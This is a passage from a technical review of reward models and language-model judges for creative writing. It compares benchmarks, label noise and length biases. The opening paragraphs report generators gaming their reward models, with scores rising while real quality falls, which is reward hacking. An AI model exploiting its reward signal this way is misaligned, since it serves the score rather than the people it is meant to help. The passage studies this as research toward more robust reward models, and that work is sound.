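Another approach is to train the reward model on altered copies of texts. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, added a loss that penalizes the model for scoring an altered copy above the original. Chatbots trained on the resulting reward models drifted less from their starting point, and another language model preferred their answers by a modest margin. In one typical comparison, the chatbot with the strengthened reward model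 won 46.1% of the time and lost 39.9%, with the rest tied. The strengthened reward models could still be manipulated.

In their counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on faults that had appeared in the generator's replies. They paired well-scored replies that showed none of the listed faults with replies that showed at least one, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000. The new reward model's pairwise accuracy was 78.6%, almost the same as before. A generator trained on it improved at first and then got worse, as the earlier one had, but its faults were mostly different.

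The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round of new human feedback slows the divergence between score and quality, but by less than the round before. Wang and colleagues saw a similar limit when they repeatedly adapted a reward model to their chatbot's latest answers without new human labels. Human judges increasingly preferred the chatbot to its starting version for three or four rounds, and then its lead shrank. A developer who trains a story generator on a contrastive score therefore needs readers to compare stories from successive stages, and should stop training when they no longer prefer the newer ones.

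## When do small fine-tuned models judge better than much larger ones?

A developer who wants to predict which of two stories readers will prefer can fine-tune a small model on readers' past choices or ask a large general model. The small model usually predicts better if it was trained on the same kind of text and the same kind of reader. On other material, it may do little better than guessing. Most published comparisons test the small model on familiar material, so they are stronger evidence that relevant data helps than that any particular model size or training method does.

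### Predicting Reddit's favourites

LitBench contains 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing, all from one Reddit forum. Fein and colleagues applied the same filters for votes, posting time and length to both sets. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 or later, so the general models are less likely to have been trained on the test stories. The test stories average 550 words.

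Fein and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared them with general models acting as zero-shot judges:

| Judge | Trained on LitBench | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, Bradley–Terry loss | Yes | 78% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, answers with a letter | Yes | 78% |
| Generative reward model that reasons first | Yes | 72% |
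| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 70.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | No | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | No | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No | 58.1% |

With 2,480 pairs, a lead of five points is too large to be chance. Careless prompting doesn't seem to explain it either. Fein and colleagues wrote several prompts, tried them on 500 training pairs, and kept the most accurate one for each model family. In some of the prompts, they asked the general judges which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, which was the outcome they had to predict.

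In the table's most telling comparison, the trained Llama model is 20 points more accurate than the untrained one of the same size.

Part of what it learned is probably the taste of one forum's users. Fein and colleagues also built a simple predictor that compares two stories on 32 features and adds up a weight for each. It was right 61.2% of the time, slightly more often than the untrained Llama and Qwen models. Stories did better if they showed the main character's private thoughts or included jokes about their own storytelling. They did worse if they explained an invented world at length or turned suddenly from despair to hope, and the latter might have lost the tearful ending some votes.

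Training the judges to reason before answering lowered their accuracy to 72%, although the larger versions reached 74%. This is weak evidence against reasoning in general, because these models learned by copying explanations from GPT-4.1, which is a less accurate judge than the models trained to answer with a letter. In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning and gave a correct verdict a higher reward if the critique before it covered the points a human critic would raise. On seven benchmarks, including LitBench, their judges with 4 and 12 billion parameters beat judges rewarded only for the right verdict. So reasoning can help a small judge if training also rewards the quality of the reasoning.

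### Fewer pairs, better filtered

Fein and colleagues tested their filters by training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on two larger sets of pairs:

- One set had 395,000 pairs. It kept the minimum of ten upvotes and the required gap in votes, but ignored which story had appeared first. Accuracy levelled off at 65%.
- The other had 1.03 million pairs. It took posting time into account but did not balance the lengths of winners and losers. Accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

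The same model did better with the 43,827 filtered pairs than with either of these sets, although the larger one had more than 20 times as many pairs. Without the posting-time filter, some stories win only because they were posted earlier, which can't be inferred from the text.

The test somewhat favours the filtered data, because the test pairs went through the same filters. A preference for long stories can only lower accuracy on a test set where length favours neither side. Forum readers may in fact prefer longer stories, in which case the unbalanced data would predict their raw votes better. Balancing still makes sense for a reward model, since a generator could easily exploit a preference for length.

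### Beyond Reddit

Fein and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter judge on new stories by using it to rank 64 machine-written stories for each of 40 prompts. Forty-six people then compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

This is a modest result for the widest gap in the ranking. It isn't directly comparable to the 78% on Reddit, because it is based on individual choices, which vary more than the totals of many votes. The experiment also had no large judge ranking the same stories, so it supports the claim that the small model's judgement carries over to machine-written stories, but not that it carries over better than Claude's.

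In an appendix to the paper, Fein and colleagues report a harder test of transfer. They ran their best judge on five existing benchmarks of writing quality, made up mostly of machine-written drafts and edited versions of them. It scored 66.8% on one and between 47.2% and 53.8% on the other four, which is about as accurate as guessing. The same judge beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Reddit stories, so doing well there evidently doesn't mean a judge can choose between two drafts of the same passage.

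### Ready-made reward models

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about scalar reward models. Its test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from fiction and poetry to advertisements and product manuals. Software removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

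The table gives the pairwise accuracy, in per cent, of all seven reward models and some of the 14 zero-shot judges:

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath, 7 billion parameters | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1 from DeepSeek-Qwen, 7 billion | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
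| RM-R1 from DeepSeek-Qwen, 14 billion | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 from Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | Zero-shot | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zero-shot | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus | Zero-shot | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | Zero-shot | 48.1 | 42.0 |

The scalar models averaged 52.7% over both languages, and the zero-shot judges averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues contrast the scalar average with 81.8% for generative reward models and infer that judging creative writing may require a model to reason before it decides. But 81.8% is the best result of a single generative model in one language, and the average for all three generative models is 64.6%. The two with 7 billion parameters both write out their reasoning, yet their English scores differ by 25 points, so reasoning alone can't account for the high score. The main visible difference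 between them is the language model each one started from.

The table of results also probably contains an error, because the English figures for AceMath and the larger Skywork model are identical in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Leaving out both rows raises the scalar average only to 54.7%, so the overall conclusion stays the same.

Ying and colleagues also stress that the models are unstable across genres. AceMath, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. However, nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the test had only 11 such pairs. A model that guessed would get two or fewer of the 11 right about 3% of the time, so we should expect a few such results among so many models and genres.

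Differences in training data most likely explain why one scalar reward model reaches 78% on LitBench while others of the same type barely beat guessing on WritingPreferenceBench. Fein and colleagues trained their model on 43,827 choices between stories and tested it on more choices from the same forum. WritingPreferenceBench tested ready-made models on material they had not been trained to judge. One was built to grade mathematics, and the Skywork models learned general preferences about chatbot answers. The Skywork models did well on the kind of material they were trained to judge, scoring above 92% on RewardBench, a standard test of chat, safety and reasoning.

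### The same models before and after story training

If this explanation is right, general reward models should also do badly on other story tests, and training on stories should make the same small model much better. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, provide evidence on both points. Their benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 prompts with four stories each, and the judge must pick the best one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs of stories and called the results StoryReward. Accuracy in per cent was:

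| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, untrained as a judge | 24.3 |
| Skywork-Reward, built on the same Llama model | 31.0 |
| StoryReward, built on the same Llama model | 61.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, untrained as a judge | 53.5 |
| StoryReward, built on the same Qwen model | 75.0 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | 32.7 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion, the best general scalar model | 49.7 |
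| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8 |
| Grok-3 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 |

Both predictions held. Training on stories added 37 points to Llama and 21.5 to Qwen, while training on general preferences added only 7 to Llama. The Skywork model and StoryReward started from the same Llama model and both give each story a score, so most of the 30-point gap between them must come from their training data.

Fine-tuning on relevant data isn't always enough for a small model to judge better than much larger ones. The Llama version of StoryReward scored below GPT-4o and Grok-3. Only the Qwen version beat them, and Qwen had been far better than Llama before fine-tuning.

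The labels are a reason for some caution. Four large language models voted for the best story, and people checked the result or ranked the stories themselves where the models disagreed strongly. A language model also labelled more than half of the training pairs, and only about 6,000 pairs were based on readership on a Chinese website. StoryReward may therefore have learned some of the large models' preferences, which the test then rewarded. In the part of the test with human-written stories, the human story was always the right answer, so a model could also score well by recognising human writing. Xia and colleagues found that general reward models tended to prefer the machine's story in these cases.

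In another experiment, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and only human annotators ranked them. In less than 30% of head-to-head comparisons, StoryReward picked a worse story than a rival reward model did. StoryReward is therefore unlikely to have learned only the labelling habits of other models or the marks of human authorship, since people ranked the stories and a model wrote all of them.

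### A small judge against a panel of large ones

Large general judges have also lost to small trained ones outside fiction. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all with the Bradley–Terry loss. They started with 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking them. They compared the results with an ensemble, a panel that combined the verdicts of all the large models they had used to label data:

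| Test | Standard model, 8 billion | Experimental model, 8 billion | Ensemble of large judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| PPE Preference | 77.3 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 83.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| RMB | 86.4 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| Average | 85.8 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

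The experimental model led by 88.6 to 86.0. Its training data also included pairs that the checks had rejected, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The standard model matched the ensemble on average, and both small models did worse on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench.

These two tests consist largely of difficult problems with a right answer, such as those in mathematics and programming. To choose between two solutions, a judge may have to work through the problem, and a scalar model has to do so in a single pass over each answer. On the reasoning questions in JudgeBench, the standard model scored 75.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini 89.8%. On the knowledge questions, the small model led by 76.6% to 67.5%. RM-Bench also depends on spotting errors, and the small models beat the ensemble there, so whether a test measures taste or correctness doesn't fully explain which judge does better.

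The large models helped to train the small one, so it is a little misleading to call this a victory over them. Liu and colleagues had annotators verify a small share of the pairs with help from search engines and language models. When they asked the large models to label more pairs, they included similar verified pairs as examples. Eight rounds of automatic filtering and correction without human guidance brought a reward model to 74.5, while eight rounds with human guidance brought it to 83.0. The small model thus learns from both the large models' labels and human corrections, which the large models don't have when they judge from a prompt alone.

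On a private set of human choices, the standard model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The version with 1.7 billion parameters agreed less often than GPT-4o, at 71.0%, but had a higher average across the seven public tests. These results don't show which model would judge stories better, because creative writing made up only about 4% of the pairs whose subject Liu and colleagues recorded, and none of the seven tests is mainly about fiction.

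### Specialists with 400 million parameters

Even smaller models can compete on a narrow task. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, started from an encoder called ModernBERT. The prompt contains both answers and ends with "The better option is choice", followed by a gap, which the model fills with the number of its choice. Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety and tested them on RewardBench. Accuracy in per cent was:

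| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400 million parameters each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Three specialists, 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One model for all three tasks, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, zero-shot | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

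The reasoning specialist matched a reward model 175 times its size, and the safety specialist was close behind. The chat specialist trailed by 11 points. Pan suggests that larger language models have an advantage at judging chat because their developers have already trained them on conversations. An extra round of training on conversations raised the chat specialist to 83.9%. This fits the suggestion, but the specialist was still well behind.

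The overall score of 86.4% depends on each question being sent to the right specialist beforehand. A single model of the same size, trained on all three kinds of data at once, scored almost 11 points lower, and even the specialists with 150 million parameters beat it. Pan also averaged the specialists' parameters to merge them into one model, but it did not perform well across all three tasks.

The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model isn't quite fair, as Pan acknowledges, because the small fine-tuned models read both answers together, while RewardBench normally has a reward model score each answer on its own. Seeing both makes it easier to detect the one line of code that differs. Chat is the closest of the three tasks to the clock story. People's preferences in chat are open-ended, and the small models were weakest there.

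### Data, objective or size?

LitBench's main result compares a small model trained on relevant data to rank stories with a large model that had no such training, so the models differ in data, training objective and size. The comparisons of CARP with GPT-J, POLAR with a 72-billion-parameter model, and GPT-2 with GPT-NeoX-20B have a similar problem. To separate the causes, we need experiments that hold most of these factors constant.

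Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the LitBench training pairs and a smaller set of greetings. Their judge first writes criteria suited to the prompt, such as atmosphere for a frightening story, and then picks the better text. Its pairwise accuracy on LitBench, in per cent, was:

| Parameters | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
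| 0.6 billion | 47.7 | 72.8 | 25.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 54.3 | 77.6 | 23.3 |
| 4 billion | 66.6 | 79.6 | 13.0 |
| 8 billion | 68.8 | 80.7 | 11.9 |

These figures presumably measure agreement with Reddit's votes, because the scores listed for Claude, GPT-4.1 and the others are the same as in LitBench. A caption instead describes the figures as agreement with commercial judges.

Before training, the largest model beat the smallest by 21 points, but afterwards the gap was 8. Size seems to matter most when a model has to use general knowledge to predict what readers want. A small model trained on tens of thousands of examples can close much of the gap. The smallest trained model was about as accurate as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

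Liu and colleagues found a similar effect of size. With their data and loss held fixed, increasing Qwen3 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the average over seven tests from 70.9 to 79.3, again about 8 points. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 85.8, 6.5 points above the Qwen model of the same size. The choice of starting model can therefore matter nearly as much as a thirteenfold increase in parameters. On StoryRMB, however, Qwen scored well above Llama.

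The choice of data made an even larger difference. Liu and colleagues used the same recipe to train a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, and the models' average scores ranged from 44.8 to 69.4. A dataset of 100,000 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, produced a judge with a below-average overall score of 61.7. But that judge scored the highest of all 39 on PPE Preference, the test built from Chatbot Arena choices. Training on all the datasets combined gave 68.9, slightly less than the best single dataset.

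Some evidence for the importance of data comes from tests whose design favours that conclusion. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained their own judge for *Echo-N1* after finding, they report, that leading general models failed to tell human conversation from a chatbot's. But the hard examples in their test came from a generator that had learned to fool a general judge. General models were bound to look poor on these, and the result doesn't show how they would do on ordinary chatbot messages.

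The training objective seems to matter less, at least among sensible choices. On LitBench, a scalar model with the Bradley–Terry loss and a generative model trained to name the better story were almost equally accurate. In Liu and colleagues' survey of older reward models, the original version of one 27-billion-parameter model had a higher average than every variant with a modified loss, though they caution that this may not hold for other models. The objective can still raise or lower accuracy by several points, as the effects of copied and rewarded reasoning on LitBench show. But no change of objective with the same data has improved accuracy as much as story training improved Llama's, which rose by 37 points.

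Fein and colleagues tested small models with and without training on LitBench's pairs, but tested large models only without it. In Wei and colleagues' results, successive increases in model size added 4.8, 2.0 and 1.1 points. If this pattern continued, a fine-tuned frontier model would score a few points above 81%. It would probably beat the small judges, and the only reason to use a small model would then be its lower cost.

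### The large judges are old

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best zero-shot judge on LitBench, came out in February 2025, and GPT-4o, the best on StoryRMB, came out in May 2024. No LitBench scores for frontier models of 2026 seem to be public. The 2026 table by Wei and colleagues repeats the earlier LitBench scores, and the published results for WritingPreferenceBench and StoryRMB stop at models from 2025. Researchers do use newer models to judge stories, as *POLARIS* (2026) does with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this does not test whether the models agree with readers.

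Large models may have caught up with small fine-tuned judges. Without fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 68.8% on LitBench, about 9 points more than the slightly smaller Qwen 2.5 that Fein and colleagues tested, although the two studies may have used different prompts. If large models have improved by even half as much, the best would be about as accurate as the fine-tuned judges of 2025.

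Newer models have not always been better judges of writing. OpenAI's o3 came out after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored below 50% on WritingPreferenceBench in both languages. *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts that included GPT-5, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best zero-shot judge overall.

In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025), a fine-tuned Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters beat GPT-5 at predicting how individual annotators would answer yes-or-no questions about stories. It did better on every measure except precision, which is the share of a model's yes answers that are right. The paper also reports that GPT-5's yes answers were almost always wrong, which is hard to reconcile with its higher precision. GPT-5 saw only one example of each annotator's answers, which is too little for any model to infer a person's taste, while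 the small model had a whole training set.

### What each judgement costs

A small difference in accuracy may matter less than the price of using the judge thousands of times. Suppose a developer wants the best of 64 drafts of the clock story. A scalar reward model reads each draft once, for 64 readings. A zero-shot judge that compares drafts in pairs needs at least 63 comparisons in a knockout tournament, or 252 readings if it sees each pair in both orders, as in LitBench. Comparing every draft with every other in both orders would take 8,064 readings.

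The computation a model needs to read each word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it uses. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Not counting the explanations it writes, running the knockout tournament with it would therefore take about 18 times as much computation as scoring the drafts with an 8-billion-parameter scalar model. A scalar model can also be smaller, usually with a modest loss of accuracy.

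Fine-tuning is an upfront expense, but it can be a small one. Fein and colleagues trained their largest judges in up to a day on a machine with eight GPUs. They estimate that the whole project, including failed runs and the tests of large judges, took 500 GPU-hours. That comes to \$500 at an assumed price of \$1 per GPU-hour, and the labels were free because they were votes.

Preference labels are expensive when there are no existing votes to use. Liu and colleagues employed fewer than 20 annotators over about nine months. They estimate that each human-checked pair cost between 10 and 70 cents. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through the full human check, so the human labels cost at most about \$350,000, not including the large models' labels or training. A smaller project could manage with much less, since in their experiments 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model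 to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

A large general judge is cheaper when there are only a few hundred stories to judge, or when there is no record of readers' choices for that kind of writing. Fein and colleagues call the best commercial models a viable alternative when there is no suitable training data. Before relying on one, a developer could ask readers to compare a few hundred pairs of the stories and check how often the judge agrees with them. The developer could also use these pairs to test a ready-made small judge, since its score on Reddit stories doesn't show whether it works on other material.

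## How much does agreement with human choices prove?

A judge that agrees with readers on 78% of story pairs may be wrong on fewer than 22% of them, because some of the remaining pairs may have the wrong label and readers may disagree with each other on others. Part of the judge's score may also come from a simple cue, such as story length. Even without these problems, the score measures agreement only on a fixed set of pairs, and a generator in training soon writes stories unlike any of them.

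Pairwise accuracy also ignores how far apart the two scores are. A judge gets full credit for a pair whether the chosen text leads by 0.01 or by 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking a reward model's calibration and its effects in use as well as its accuracy on unseen pairs. A judge is calibrated if the probabilities its scores imply match how often readers make those choices, so that readers choose the first text about 70% of the time when the scores imply a 70% chance. If two judges are both right on 75% of pairs, but one's scores always imply 99% certainty and the other's always imply 75%, only the second is calibrated.

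### Wrong labels

Suppose 80% of the labels in a test are right and the errors are random. A perfect judge will disagree with every wrong label, so it scores 80%. A judge with a true accuracy of a agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

observed accuracy = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

The best zero-shot judge scored 73% on LitBench, which then corresponds to a true accuracy of about 88%. The best small judges that Fein and colleagues trained scored 78%, which corresponds to about 97%. If 90% of the labels were right, the true accuracies would be only 79% and 85%.

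The share of correct labels in LitBench is unknown, but it can't be much below 80% if the errors are random. The largest judge that Wei and colleagues trained scored 80.7%, and even a perfect judge would be expected to score only 80% if 80% of the labels were correct.

The estimated share of wrong labels varies widely across other datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to flag labels likely to be wrong. It flagged 1.4% of one safety dataset, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of choices between chatbot answers, and SHP is a collection based on Reddit votes, whose method LitBench follows.

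The highest estimates of label error are probably too high. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF were randomly wrong, a perfect judge would agree with 61% of them, yet *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports 72% agreement for an ordinary reward model. One likely reason for the high estimate is that Pan and colleagues seem to have labelled each answer separately, since their 321,600 samples are exactly twice the number of training pairs. A good answer that lost to a better one would then look like a labelling error.

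Pan and colleagues also stress that errors are more common on some items than others, which can make the correction above badly misleading. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with 95% of labels right, and half are close, with 65% right, so the average is still 80%. A judge that gets every easy pair right and guesses on the close ones would agree with 72.5% of the labels. Its true accuracy is 75%, but the correction would give 87.5%.

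Errors in the labels can also favour one judge over another. If a forum's members tend to vote for well-known authors, a judge trained on their votes may learn to recognise those authors' styles. It gains points for agreeing with wrong labels, and a zero-shot judge loses points for disagreeing with them. The 97% figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how noise can affect scores.

### How precise is the score?

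Any test uses a limited number of pairs, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. For an accuracy p measured on n pairs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 2,480 pairs, it is about 1.7 points either way for scores of 73% and 78%.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but some of them share a story. Fein and colleagues built their 2,480 test pairs from 3,543 stories, and pairs with no story in common would have required 4,960. A judge that overrates one story may therefore get several pairs wrong. If the 2,480 pairs are only as informative as 1,240 independent ones, the margin grows to about 2.4 points.

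When two judges see the same pairs, the margin of error for the difference between their scores depends on how often only one of them is right. If this happens on a quarter of the pairs, a 5-point lead has a margin of error of about 2 points, or nearly 3 if the information is halved again. The small judges' lead on LitBench is larger than either margin.

### One scale for every reader

A single score per text assumes that all readers share one scale of quality, apart from random variation. Suppose 60% of readers like restraint and choose the tea ending over the tearful one 90% of the time. The other 40% like open emotion and choose the tea ending only 10% of the time. Overall, the tea ending wins 58% of choices:

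0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Every reader has a strong preference for one ending. Within each group, the Bradley–Terry score difference would be 2.2, in opposite directions. The best score difference for all readers together is only 0.32, which can look like near indifference.

A judge with one score for each ending can agree with at most 58% of these choices, while a judge given each reader's group could agree with 90%. If each reader were instead nearly indifferent and chose the tea ending 58% of the time, information about the readers wouldn't raise the 58% limit. Nobody could tell these two situations apart from a dataset with one anonymous choice per pair. If a test uses the majority's choice as its label, a judge that prefers the tea ending scores 100% on this pair, although 42% of individual choices went the other way.

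Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, found signs of such differences in 10,794 choices from Chatbot Arena, all on creative or everyday requests. Two annotators checked 50 of the answer pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92%. Seven ordinary reward models agreed with the users only 60% to 69% of the time, although they scored 59% to 84% on RewardBench 2, which focuses more on correctness.

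Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4o write criteria that would favour each answer, such as detail for one and brevity for the other. This turned every choice into two test questions with opposite answers. A judge that ignores the criteria must get one of the two wrong. On topics kept out of training, the results in per cent were:

| Judge | User's choice | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, trained without criteria | 64.6 | 35.4 |
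| Same model, untrained, given the criteria | 86.2 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4.1, given the criteria | 95.7 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, trained with criteria | 97.0 | 97.5 |

GPT-4.1's lower score on the opposite choices suggests that it partly followed popular taste even when the criteria pointed the other way.

The scores near 97% show that the small judge can apply a stated preference, not that it can predict what people like. GPT-4o wrote each set of criteria after reading both answers, so the criteria largely indicate which answer won. A reader would have to know what they wanted and be able to say it before the judge could apply their preference.

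Changing the criteria can also nearly reverse a ranking of chatbots. When Jia and colleagues asked for depth, their judge ranked DeepSeek-R1 first of twelve and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. When they asked for brevity, the two swapped places. The correlation between the rankings was −0.83, where −1 would mean exactly the reverse order. Any single ranking of these chatbots would therefore suit some users poorly.

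*RMGAP* tests stated preferences in a similar way. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 requests, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. They then wrote a more specific prompt to suit each answer. For a request about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, preferred the matching answer in 70.0% of pairs.

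Picking the matching answer out of all four was much harder, because one wrong comparison is enough to rule out the best answer. The highest score was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. A developer who uses a judge to choose among drafts should therefore test it on that task, since pairwise accuracy overstates its reliability there.

*RMGAP* also reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, the general model that scored 49.3%, did this in only 16% of cases, so its choice of a story could depend on the wording of the request.

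These results concern artificial preferences, since models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and no reader chose between those answers. The prompts also state what the user wants, whereas the voters in LitBench never stated what they wanted.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why people disagree. Seven people compared pairs of answers on particular qualities, such as specificity, and picked an overall winner. On 21 pairs selected because language models disagreed about them, two people picked the same winner 57.6% of the time but agreed on the particular qualities 92.8% of the time. Readers of the clock story might agree that the tea ending is quieter and the tearful one warmer, but differ on which quality matters more. The human sample is tiny, but 19 language models showed the same pattern on a much larger collection. Even when two models picked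 different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of particular qualities.

Cao and colleagues then kept each model's verdicts on 87 qualities and used labelled choices to learn how much weight to give each one. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. With only 256 labels per dataset, this worked better than fine-tuning for all four models they tested. A few hundred choices from a particular group of readers might likewise be enough to learn weights for CARP's critiques, which have none.

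### Length and other shortcuts

Before Fein and colleagues balanced LitBench, always picking the longer story would have given the right answer 65% of the time. To remove this shortcut, they grouped pairs into 100 bins by how much the two stories differed in length, then dropped pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common in each bin. Making the winner longer in half of all pairs would not have been enough. If winners were 400 words longer in half of the pairs and 20 words shorter in the rest, a judge could get every pair right by picking the longer story when the difference was large and the shorter one when it was small.

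Another solution is to use texts of similar length, as *Beyond Correctness* did. Formatting needs its own control, such as RM-Bench's matched styles, because some judges favour answers with headings and lists. It also helps to report accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen text is longer and pairs where it is shorter. If a judge scores 90% on the first group and 60% on the second, the 75% average alone would hide its bias toward longer texts.

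Oprea and Bâra studied simple features of this kind using HH-RLHF. They trained ten models on the text alone, then again with four extra measurements for each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. All ten improved. The pairwise accuracy of the best one was:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 74% |
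| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and all four | 83% |

The four measurements added a total of 16 points when used separately but only 11 when used together, so they probably overlap. Oprea and Bâra attribute the improvement to interactions between features that are weak individually. This is possible, but the table doesn't show it.

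The gain from length is surprising because chosen and rejected answers had similar average lengths, at 956 and 940 characters. Refusals were also about equally common in both groups, at 72% to 73%. Perhaps people wanted longer answers to some questions and shorter ones to others. If so, length can be a useful shortcut even when the averages are similar, and a test needs to balance length within each kind of request.

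Oprea and Bâra also warn that training may amplify small biases in the data. However, their bias analysis mainly compares the answers that people chose and rejected, so it doesn't show how much the trained models amplify these differences. They didn't test the models on another dataset, where the same features might be less useful.

### More accurate judges, worse training

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy and then use it to train a generator. POLAR already gave reason for doubt, because its training on policies improved the generators without improving the larger version's test accuracy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied the problem for stories, in experiments with four stages:

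1. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 LitBench pairs and called it Gold. It agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.
2. Gold relabelled about 21,800 further pairs of human-written stories, which they used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.
3. Each small judge then trained a story generator. The generator wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and a DPO update favoured the winner.
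4. Gold compared stories from different points in the generators' training. Raychev and colleagues turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

There were two kinds of small judge. Answer-only judges were trained to name the better story by imitating Gold's labels. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the right verdict.

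On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the thinking judges agreed with Gold more often at every size. In one experiment, training raised the accuracy of a thinking judge with 4 billion parameters from 60.0% to 83.2%. But when the judges trained generators, the answer-only judges usually produced the higher-rated one. The table compares the highest ratings that generators reached with each kind of judge:

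| Generator (billion parameters) | Judge (billion parameters) | Answer-only lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

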